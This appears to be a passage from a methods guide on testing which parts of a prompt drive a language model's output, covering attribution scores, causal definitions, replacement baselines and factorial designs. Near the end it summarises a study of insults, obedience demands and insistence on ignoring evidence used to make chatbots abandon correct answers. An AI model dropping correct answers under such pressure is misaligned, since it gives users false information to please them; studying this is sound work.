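$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its first } i \text{ words in the chosen order})\bigr]$$

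Comprehensiveness is measured by removing words in order, starting with the one ranked most important. A high score means the output fell quickly, so the top words were necessary. For sufficiency, the least important words are removed first, and a low score means the output fell little even when only the top words remained, so those words were sufficient.

The best possible scores depend on how the model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compare two small functions:

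$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4) \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

All four inputs start at 1, so both functions start at 1. Deleting $x_1$ doesn't change the OR function's output, but deleting $x_2$ as well lowers it by 0.7. Deleting $x_3$ leaves the loss at 0.7, and deleting $x_4$ brings it to 1. The average loss is 0.6, and no order gives a higher one. In the AND function, deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.7 and deleting $x_3$ next lowers it to 0, for an average loss of 0.925. The best sufficiency scores are 0.325 for OR and 0.65 for AND. Even a perfect ranking would therefore score poorly on comprehensiveness for OR and on sufficiency for AND.

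Trained models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could give. On a set of news articles, rescaling greatly changed how the models ranked on comprehensiveness (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.25) but hardly changed how explanation methods ranked within a model (0.90). Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared unscaled scores across models.

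Another common check, sensitivity-*n*, is impossible to pass under OR. It requires each input's score to equal the effect of deleting that input alone, and the scores to add up to the effect of deleting them all. With two inputs that are both on, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both scores must be zero, but they must also add up to one because deleting both changes the output from one to zero.

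Some attribution methods estimate necessity and sufficiency separately. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) do this in two steps in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*. To estimate sufficiency, they collect inputs similar to the original whose prediction stayed the same when they randomly changed the other features, then change the feature of interest and count how often the prediction changes. To estimate necessity, they collect inputs whose prediction changed when they changed the feature of interest, then change the other features instead and count how often the prediction stays the same.

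The names can mislead because they describe changing the feature. If changing a feature is sufficient to alter the prediction, the feature's original value was necessary for the original prediction, in the sense used for prompts above. The method also merges the two estimates into one weighted score, which makes features easy to rank. But like the Shapley value, this score can be the same for features that matter in opposite ways.

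### When one input depends on the other

AND and OR treat their two inputs alike. In other cases, one input matters only if the other is present, while the other matters regardless. Suppose a prompt about a medicine contains the instructions *End with one safety warning* ($A$) and *Give every warning in both English and French* ($B$), and the output measure is the number of warnings in the reply. If the model follows instructions and adds no warnings of its own, the result is

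$$f = A + AB$$

| Instructions present | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| $A$ only | 1 |
| $B$ only | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

The language instruction does nothing unless the reply contains a warning to translate, while the warning instruction works with or without the language instruction. An experimenter who only added each instruction to the empty prompt would conclude that the language instruction has no effect. An experimenter who only removed each one from the full prompt would find that both matter, but might miss that the language instruction depends on the other.

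The interaction term is still the same in both directions. Adding $A$ raises the effect of $B$ from 0 to 1, and adding $B$ raises the effect of $A$ from 1 to 2. Both increases equal $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1$, since swapping the inputs only swaps the two middle terms. The inputs differ in the effect each has when the other is absent, which the interaction term doesn't show. To support a claim of one-way dependence, a researcher therefore needs to report the effect of each input with and without the other.

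This subtraction undermines one attempt to measure direction. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, argue that in a negative film review "not" changes the contribution of "funny" differently from how "funny" changes that of "not". Their score for a pair of words is the average difference between one word's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent. This is the same symmetric sum, with weights that don't change when the words swap places, so an exact calculation would give the same number in both directions. The differences they report probably come from estimating the score with random samples.

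Masoomi and colleagues avoid the subtraction by calculating one word's Shapley value using only the backgrounds that contain a second word. They applied this to a network that classified the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. Going by its ordinary Shapley value, "surprisingly" seemed to push strongly towards a positive judgement. But it had no influence when "worst" was present, whereas "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. When either "worst" or "awful" was present, the other had no influence, as with two inputs to an OR.

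The score finds words that suppress the effect of other words, but it can miss cases where one word has an effect only when another is present. In the two-warnings example, each instruction has an effect when the other is present, so the score would show influence in both directions. Only a test without the other instruction would show that the instruction about languages depends on it.

### Why the order of the words matters

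Most language models that write text read from left to right, and this creates a stricter asymmetry. The model computes a set of activations at each token, and its design prevents it from using any later token to do so. If $h_t$ stands for the activations at position $t$, then

$$h_t = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Changing a token can affect the activations and next-token predictions at its own position and later ones, but not at earlier ones. In the imaginary Nobel circuit, a head can copy "Nobel" forward to "Peace", but not the reverse.

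Suppose a prompt contains a long contract followed by the question *Can the tenant keep a dog?* The model processes the contract the same way whatever the question is, because the question comes later. If the question comes first, the model can use it while processing every clause. The two prompts contain the same sentences but can produce different answers, so sentence order is a separate factor. Likewise, a justification that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer.

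This rule does not make later words less important for the final answer, because the model writes the answer after reading both parts of the prompt. The question about the dog can determine which clause matters even though it comes last. Order also doesn't explain the one-way dependence in the example of the two warnings, where the instruction about languages could come first and still have no effect without the other. The rule doesn't apply to models such as BERT, which read in both directions.

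Adding letters to the end of a word can cause an apparent violation, because the model may split the whole word into different tokens. This changes the input slightly before the place where the experimenter typed.

### What should "drives" mean when the tests disagree?

If the prompt mentions Monday twice, removing either mention alone leaves the answer unchanged because the other remains. By the removal test, which corresponds to what lawyers call the "but-for" test, neither mention drives the answer.

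In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gives a more detailed account, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary for a fire either, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie calls the short circuit an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if $P$ occurs exactly when "$A$ and $X$, or $Y$" holds, and neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. Here $X$ is whatever else $A$ needs to produce $P$, and $Y$ covers every other way to produce $P$.

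Most sentences that influence the output are like this. The Monday sentence needs the delivery time to produce "Thursday", and another sentence could have supplied the day. But to say that $A$ caused $P$ on a particular occasion, Mackie usually also requires that no other sufficient condition for $P$ was present. If the prompt states the fact twice, each copy completes a sufficient condition without the other, so neither counts as the cause. Mackie allows for exceptions and presents these requirements as part of what people often mean when they say that one thing caused another.

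Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, reach a different result by letting the investigator change other facts, within limits, before applying the but-for test. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If the fire needs both matches, each match passes the ordinary test. If either match is enough, the investigator first imagines that the second arsonist dropped nothing, and then the fire depends on the first. Each match is therefore a cause in both cases. For a prompt that states a fact twice, this method means deleting one copy before testing the other, which is the addition test.

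*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the investigator to hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Under this definition, if either of two matches is enough to start a fire, neither match alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each is part of a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) takes nearly the opposite view. On that view, the pair is the cause when the fire needs both matches. When either is enough, one match or the other is the cause, but nothing determines which.

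| Account | Both needed (AND) | Either enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each is a cause | Neither is |
| Mackie | Each is a cause | Neither is |
| Halpern and Pearl | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern (2015) | Each is a cause | Only the pair is |
| *What caused what?* | Only the pair is | One or the other is |

These accounts agree about what would have happened in every case and disagree only about what to call a cause. Examples don't settle which definition to use, because each one gives odd results in some cases. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to use the poison. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, the antidote is a cause of survival because it would have mattered if the assassin had used the poison. Similarly, the instruction *Never reveal the password* would be a cause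 of a model not revealing the password in a conversation where nobody asked for it. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) calls a problem with the Halpern-Pearl definition a "serious defect" and repairs it by considering which situations are normal, but using this repair on a prompt requires someone to decide what is normal for that prompt.

The results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier definitions, the two people who voted for B did not cause A's victory. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, those two voters become causes of it. Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence and argue that the debate should be about how best to describe the situation. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one. Checking these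 definitions is also intractable in general, as *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) notes, so nobody could apply them to every word of a long prompt.

A graded measure can keep some of the information that a yes-or-no verdict loses. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The measure distinguishes AND, where each input has a responsibility of 1, from OR, where each has 1/2, although the Shapley value treats the two cases alike. It also gives 1/2 to each of the three complaints that both removal and addition missed. The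 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which a version of this measure was better than the simple but-for test at predicting how people assigned responsibility within a group.

For most work on prompts, reporting which test was run is clearer than arguing about what "drives" means. Under OR, where either of two sentences is enough to produce a behaviour, someone who wants to stop the behaviour has to remove both. Someone who wants to know whether a sentence could produce it needs the addition test, which would show that each sentence can do so alone.

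## Does the way an input is removed decide the result?

Removing a factor and adding it both require a version of the prompt without the factor, and there is usually more than one way to make it. In the parcel prompt, an experimenter could delete *The parcel left Rotterdam on Monday*, cover it with blanks, or change "Monday" to another day. Each edit should make "Thursday" less likely, but probably by a different amount.

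In the formula for the single-factor effect, this choice is the replacement value, $x_i'$. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) express it as the question "Compared to what?" They argue that every such score depends on assumptions about the answer.

### What each replacement measures

Deleting text shows how the model responds to a prompt that never contained it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines input ablation as deletion, which suits cases where the writer could have left the text out. But deletion also moves every later token to an earlier position and can change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by leaving the text in place and blocking attention to the chosen tokens, which requires access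 to the model's internals.

A mask token marks where a word is without showing which word it is. This works for BERT, which learned by predicting masked words, and for the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Models that write from left to right don't normally have this training, so a mask is unfamiliar input for them.

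Researchers also replace an input with a blank or average value, such as a grey patch in a photograph or zeros in place of a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). The result shows how much the output changes when the input is set to that reference value. An input that already equals the reference scores zero, however much the model relies on it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of average height and weight, whose measurements both score zero when the reference is the average.

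Replacing a factor with its values from many other texts and averaging the results shows why this input gets a different output from a typical one, though some of the combinations may make no sense. A language model can instead suggest words that fit the rest of the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ReAgent that replaces each token with plausible alternatives. This shows how much the output depends on the actual word rather than another plausible one.

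These methods can rank the same words differently. Suppose a simple model scores hotel reviews by giving 3 points for "clean", −3 for "dirty", 2 for "friendly", −2 for "rude" and 0 for any other word. It gives *The room was clean and the staff were rude* a score of 1. In other reviews, 80% of rooms are clean and 20% dirty, while 90% of staff are friendly and 10% rude. A language model that fills the gaps predicts that complaints will occur together. It fills the gap with "dirty" 80% of the time when the staff are rude, and with "friendly" 95% of the time when the room is clean.

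| Replacement | Effect of "clean" | Effect of "rude" | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 3.0 | −2.0 | "clean" |
| The word in another review | 1.2 | −3.6 | "rude" |
| A word that fits the sentence | 4.8 | −3.8 | "clean" |

For example, the words other reviews use for the staff average $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.6$ points, which is 3.6 more than "rude". "Rude" comes first in that row because most reviewers like the staff. All three rows use the same model, and each ranking is correct for its own comparison.

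A replacement can also add evidence of its own. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) trained BERT to judge film reviews and replaced words in the sentence "plot is fun but confusing". The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability, so "practice" was not a neutral substitute for "plot". Lu proposes giving more weight to replacements that give the model little information about the answer.

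### Does the output change because the text is odd?

Deleting "clean" from the hotel review leaves *The room was and the staff were rude*. A language model has seen few sentences like this in training, so its output may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing word. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data *out of distribution*.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this problem can be for an image classifier that was right 76.68% of the time. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to identify most of the photographs, but the original network had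 never learned to use such images.

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called remove-and-retrain. The researchers rank the pixels with an attribution method, replace the top-ranked ones in both the training and test images, and train a new network. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

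Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar, but it also means testing a different network. If the removed information also appears elsewhere in the image, the new network may learn to use that copy even though the original ignored it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy the new network can reach depends on how much information about the right answer remains in the altered images. The test is therefore better evidence about the data than about the original model.

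One of Hooker and colleagues' own simulations shows the difference. Only four of its sixteen inputs carried the signal, but the same random disturbance affected all sixteen. The original model's accuracy fell quickly as the other twelve inputs were replaced, while a retrained model's accuracy did not fall. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining was misleading. But the original model probably did depend on those twelve inputs, because they can help a model estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four that carry the signal.

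*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes image classifiers that gave the wrong answer no matter which small part of a photograph was masked. The classifiers seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask. As a result, explanations from LIME, a popular method that relies on masking, could be indistinguishable from random ones.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Since every method removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were. Accuracy was highest when they replaced tokens with a mask token or hid them from attention. Compared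 with the best method, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points, and setting their embeddings to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points.

Averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggested was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. The lower accuracy doesn't show whether the suggested words made the text strange or gave the model different information. "Dirty", for example, fits in a hotel review but can change the correct answer.

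Hase and colleagues' solution is to add texts with words removed to the training data, so that the model learns to handle them. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The choice of removal method then made almost no difference. This is practical for someone about to train a classifier, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to test an existing chatbot.

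### Fluent replacements and small amounts of noise

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied the kind of model that writes from left to right. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in 200 film-review sentences and counted a result as off-distribution if it was less likely than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, a small Google model, the results were:

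| Replacement | Share of texts off-distribution |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 20% to 81% |
| Hiding tokens from attention | 63% to 81% |
| Mask token | 93% to 99% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 1% to 11% |

The ranges come from three ways of choosing which words to replace and, in the last row, three rewriting models. The two methods that worked best for BERT usually produced off-distribution text for Gemma, so advice about replacement values for one kind of model may not apply to another.

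The choice of replacement also affected the conclusions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked several attribution methods by how few of their top-ranked words had to change before the model's answer flipped. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, these rankings agreed well across the three rewriting models but poorly across the other replacements. For a version of Gemma trained on the review task, all the replacements gave similar rankings, and fewer than 3% of the altered texts counted as off-distribution. The similar rankings suggest that the choice of replacement mattered less for this model. The low off-distribution figure is weak evidence by itself, because such training can make a model worse at recognising unusual text.

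The experimenters gave their rewriting models a target answer, and the models generated replacement words meant to produce it. The test therefore shows whether changing certain words can flip the answer. Measuring the effect of a typical replacement would require generating replacements without specifying a target answer.

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a token's embedding, which avoids introducing new words. They find how much noise they can add to each token before the model's top answer changes, then add the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn. A token's score is how much this lowers the probability of the original answer. On average across six language models, this method scored higher on all three tasks than one that blocks out parts of the input. However, the noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the result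 shows the model's sensitivity to a change that no user could type.

Their measure of success also somewhat favours their method, because the measure blanks out random parts of the embeddings, which is much like adding noise. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this kind of match between test and method can decide which method wins, even for a model that only multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting $x_i$ to zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever $x_i$ was. A test that uses zeros therefore favours methods that score inputs by $w_i x_i$, while a test that uses noise favours methods that score them by $w_i$ alone.

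Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the methods' ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image. The replacements that removed the most information tended to make the images least realistic, and no standard replacement did well on both measures. Text has a similar trade-off. Replacing a word with "dirty" reads more naturally than leaving a gap, but "dirty" has a meaning of its own.

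### What a response to odd text can show

One reply to the off-distribution objection is that the edit still changed the model's output, however odd the text. Hase and colleagues accept this. A model trained on such text might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

The reply is enough to defend the claim that this particular edit changes this model's output, and also claims about robustness, which matter because people do send chatbots unfinished sentences and badly copied text. But the reply doesn't show that the model was using the word's meaning when it answered the intact prompt.

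Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask produces an input that never appeared in that training, so the output depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting values. If two copies of the model both give "awful" a 95% probability of being negative, but one gives the mask 50% and the other 10%, the effect of "awful" is 45 points in one copy and 85 in the other. Most people would expect a score for "awful" to describe what the model had learned about that word, but this difference comes entirely from the mask.

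The objection is weaker when the edited text still reads normally. Deleting the Monday sentence from the parcel prompt leaves four grammatical sentences, so odd grammar can't explain why "Thursday" became less likely. When an edit does leave broken text, the experimenter can compare it with a reference edit that damages the grammar in a similar way, such as deleting an unimportant word.

### When one input is a copy of another

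Suppose a form asks the same yes-or-no question twice, and a program reads only the first answer. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the program computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Everyone answers consistently, so $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and half of the people say yes. For someone who says yes twice, the output is 1, and changing $x_2$ to 0 leaves it at 1. Changing $x_2$ on any other form also leaves the output unchanged, so $x_2$ has no effect at any background.

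Now suppose an attribution method fills in missing answers with values consistent with the known ones. When neither answer is known, the average output is ½. When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, $x_1$ must also be 1, so the average rises to 1. The method gives $x_2$ credit for this rise, although the program never reads $x_2$.

The two ways of filling in the missing inputs are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

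Here $S$ is the set of known inputs and $\bar S$ is the set of missing inputs. The *conditional* version draws the missing inputs from cases that match the known ones. The *interventional* version draws them from all cases.

| Known inputs | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value is ¼ for both inputs in the conditional version. In the interventional version, it is ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

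Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the interventional version. They distinguish facts about a person from the values someone enters into a program. The person's two answers are correlated, but an experimenter can change either entry without changing the person. Only the entries cause the output, so the experimenter doesn't need to know what causes what in the outside world.

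Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to giving credit to unused inputs. They trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, but it used only three. The conditional method gave credit to the other seven as well, including the patient's sex. An auditor who relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that the model used sex.

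The second problem they found is that all ten measurements get the same Shapley value when no two patients share an exact value on any of them. One value is then enough to identify the patient, so whichever measurement becomes known first gets all the credit. Long prompts are almost all unique too, so an experimenter usually can't find real prompts that match part of one and would need a language model to write them.

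The argument for the conditional version is again the off-distribution objection. The interventional version tests the model on inputs that never occur, such as a form with yes to one question and no to its copy, and if such inputs never appeared in training, the model's response to them may be arbitrary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. An applicant refused a loan, for example, wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In an experiment on loan data, they set each applicant's inputs to their average values in order of importance, and the predicted risk of default fell much more when the order came from the interventional scores. This was almost guaranteed, because for their type of model the interventional score is exactly the effect of setting an input to its average.

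The opposite case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model tended to pick one gene from each group of similar ones. The conditional scores spread credit across each group and so found more of the 40. But interventional scores did about as well with a different model that spread its weights across similar genes. That model trained in seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

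Conditional scores can also show when a model's inputs indirectly carry information that someone deliberately left out. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it body mass index. The index still had a nonzero conditional score because it was correlated with inputs such as waist size. A bank that removes race from its data may likewise want to know whether the remaining inputs still carry information about race.

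Three programs, one reading the first answer, one the second, and one the average of the two, would give the same outputs and the same conditional scores for every form in the example. Interventional scores would distinguish the programs, but only by using forms with contradictory answers. The difference between the programs has no practical effect until someone changes one answer or the form drops a question. The interventional version is usually the right one for an experimenter who wants to know which part of a prompt a model uses, since it matches what happens when a person edits one part and leaves the rest alone. The conditional version shows what an input indicates about the likely output, whether or not the model uses that input.

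People may also find the interventional kind easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that draws every missing input independently as the clearest, although it produces even more impossible combinations. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises both kinds for cases where one input causes another. If a person works longer hours, for example, their income may rise too. The interventional kind changes only the hours and misses this indirect effect, while the conditional kind can also credit income for what it reveals about hours. Predicting what would happen if the person really worked more requires knowing how hours affect income.

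### What to report about the replacement value

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that researchers should report with attribution scores.

When testing a prompt, the experimenter should give the exact replacement text and say what happened to the surrounding spaces and punctuation. If the replacements came from other texts, readers need to know which texts, how many samples, and whether the choice depended on the rest of the prompt. If a language model wrote them, the experimenter should name the model, include its instructions, and say whether it was told which answer the experimenter wanted.

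It also helps to report how likely the edited text was under the model being tested, and to repeat the most important results with a second kind of replacement. If the two replacements give different results, as they do for the hotel review, both results belong in the report. "Rude" is the most important word in that review by only one of the comparisons, so a fuller statement would be that it lowered the score by 3.6 points compared with the words other guests used for the staff, and by 2 points compared with leaving the word out.

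## Does an effect found in one prompt hold in others?

In the simple hotel-review model, "clean" adds 3 points in every review. In a language model, two factors can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, the effect of the sentence about Sundays depends on the day of departure. An effect measured in one prompt can therefore have a different size, or even the opposite direction, in another.

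The interaction is the effect of one factor when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent. Under AND and OR, adding an input never lowers the output, but some interactions reverse an effect completely. Suppose a chatbot receives questions in English or French and replies in the same language unless the prompt contains the instruction *Reply in the other language*. The output measure is 1 if the reply is in French.

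| Question | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| French | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Logicians call this pattern XOR ("exclusive or") because the output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is present. The interaction is −2. If half the questions are in French, the instruction changes the language of every reply but has no effect on the overall share of French replies. A tester who used only English questions would conclude that the instruction produces French replies, while a tester who used only French questions would conclude that it prevents them.

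MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris also use XOR as an example in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, and point out that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming they are zero. They suggest removing several inputs together and comparing the loss with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, which takes few runs. In the parcel prompt, the separate losses from deleting the Monday sentence and the delivery time add up to 1.24, but the loss from deleting both is only 0.66. A mismatch proves that the inputs interact. If the two figures match, the inputs may not interact, or their interactions may cancel out.

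### The same rates can interact on one scale and not on another

Suppose a model leaves the safety warning out of 10% of its answers about medicines. Adding *Be brief* to the prompt raises this to 20%, adding *The user is a doctor* also raises it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 36%. Whether the two sentences interact depends on how the researcher measures the change:

| Measure | Effect of *Be brief* alone | Effect when the user is a doctor | Interaction |
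|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +16 | +6 |
| Logarithm of the rate | +0.69 | +0.59 | −0.11 |
| Log-odds | +0.81 | +0.81 | 0 |

The odds of leaving out the warning are 1 to 9 with neither sentence, 1 to 4 with either sentence alone, and 9 to 16 with both. Each sentence multiplies the odds by 2.25 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The corresponding rates are 10%, 20% and 36%, so adding a sentence when the other is already present has a larger effect in percentage points (16 rather than 10) but a smaller one in the logarithm of the rate, since it multiplies the rate by 1.8 rather than 2.

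A claim that two factors interact must therefore include the scale, unless the effect of one factor reverses direction. A factor that raises the rate in one background and lowers it in another does so on all three scales, and on any other scale where a higher rate gets a higher number.

Someone who wants to know how many patients will miss a warning needs the effect in percentage points. Log-odds may be more useful for predicting the effect in a prompt with a very different starting rate. An edit that lowers a rate from 60% to 40% can't take 20 points off a rate of 3%, but it could reduce the odds by the same factor in both prompts.

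### How much a one-at-a-time plan leaves out

A prompt with ten optional sentences has 1,024 versions. Testing one sentence at a time uses 11 of them, about 1%: the full prompt and the ten versions with one sentence missing. If each sentence has the same effect whichever other sentences are present, those 11 results determine the other 1,013. The 11 results can't show whether this condition holds, because none of the versions tested leaves out two sentences together.

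In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni made a similar argument about inputs that vary continuously, such as a price or a temperature. They wrote for people who build mathematical models of things like rivers and chemical reactions, and who usually test those models by moving one input at a time away from its best estimate.

Let each of $k$ inputs run from −1 to 1, with the best estimates at 0. The possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 2. Each test moves a distance of at most 1 from the centre, so every tested point lies in the ball of radius 1 that just fits inside the cube. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

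$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2 + 1)}$$

where $\Gamma(k/2+1)$ is the factorial of $k/2$ when $k$ is even. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Nearly all of a ten-dimensional cube lies outside the ball, where several inputs are far from their usual values at once. Even 0.25% is generous, since the plan tests only points on the ten axes.

The calculation shows how much the plan leaves untested, not how wrong its conclusions are. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article for the Barcelona university magazine UABDivulga, Saltelli adds that the results are good only if the model is linear. That is slightly too strict, because the plan also works for curved effects as long as each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. It fails in cases like Saltelli's example of a chemical reaction that explodes only at a particular combination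 of inputs.

The practice is still common. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that 42% did not properly explore the possible inputs.

One remedy is to repeat the one-factor tests from different starting points. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) recommends a radial design as an improvement that needs few runs. The experimenter picks a starting point at random, changes each factor in turn from there, and then does the same from other random starting points. Ten yes/no factors and twenty starting points take 220 runs and give twenty effects for each factor, so the experimenter can look at their spread as well as their average. In the example with the two languages, the instruction's average effect would be close to zero, but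 the individual effects would all be +1 or −1, which would show that the instruction matters.

### Varying several factors in one experiment

A full factorial design runs every combination. Three yes/no factors give eight prompts, and each result contributes to the estimate for all three factors. The estimated effect of $A$ is the average of the four results with $A$ minus the average of the four without it:

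$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b,c} y(1,b,c) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b,c} y(0,b,c)$$

Here $y(a,b,c)$ is the measured output for one combination. The same eight runs also provide comparisons of four results with four for $B$ and for $C$. An experimenter who changes one factor at a time needs 16 runs to get comparisons of that size, four of the starting prompt and four with each factor changed. Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, likewise reports a twofold gain in efficiency. The gain grows with the number of factors. For $k$ factors, with equally many runs of each prompt, the one-at-a-time plan needs $(k+1)/2$ times as many runs, or 5.5 times as many for ten factors.

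The same calculation applies to sampled responses. Suppose someone can collect 800 responses to test three factors, each with two settings. A factorial design collects 100 responses for each of the eight prompts, so every factor is tested by comparing 400 responses with 400. One-at-a-time tests use only four prompts, with 200 responses each, so each comparison is 200 with 200. For rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points each way in the factorial design and about 10 in one-at-a-time tests.

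Medical researchers use factorial designs to test several components of a treatment with fewer patients. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants to test seven components of a depression treatment. Seven separate trials of the same size would have needed 4,424.

The factorial design estimates an input's average effect across combinations of the other inputs, while changing one input at a time estimates its effect in the starting prompt. An investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved in a particular incident needs the effect in that prompt, and the average over seven other versions may not be relevant.

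A factorial design can also measure interactions, but less precisely than average effects. An interaction is a difference of differences, so estimating it means comparing four groups, each a quarter of the data, instead of two halves. Its standard error is twice as large, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many responses.

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a full factorial design to study whether manipulative phrasing makes chatbots give up correct answers. The system instruction told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: demands for obedience, insults, approval that depends on compliance, and insistence that the model ignore contrary evidence. They tested all 32 combinations on multiple-choice questions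 from two collections with about 30,000 items. Insisting that the model ignore evidence had the largest effect. Some of the other effects had opposite signs in different models, so a defence that helps one model could be useless for another.

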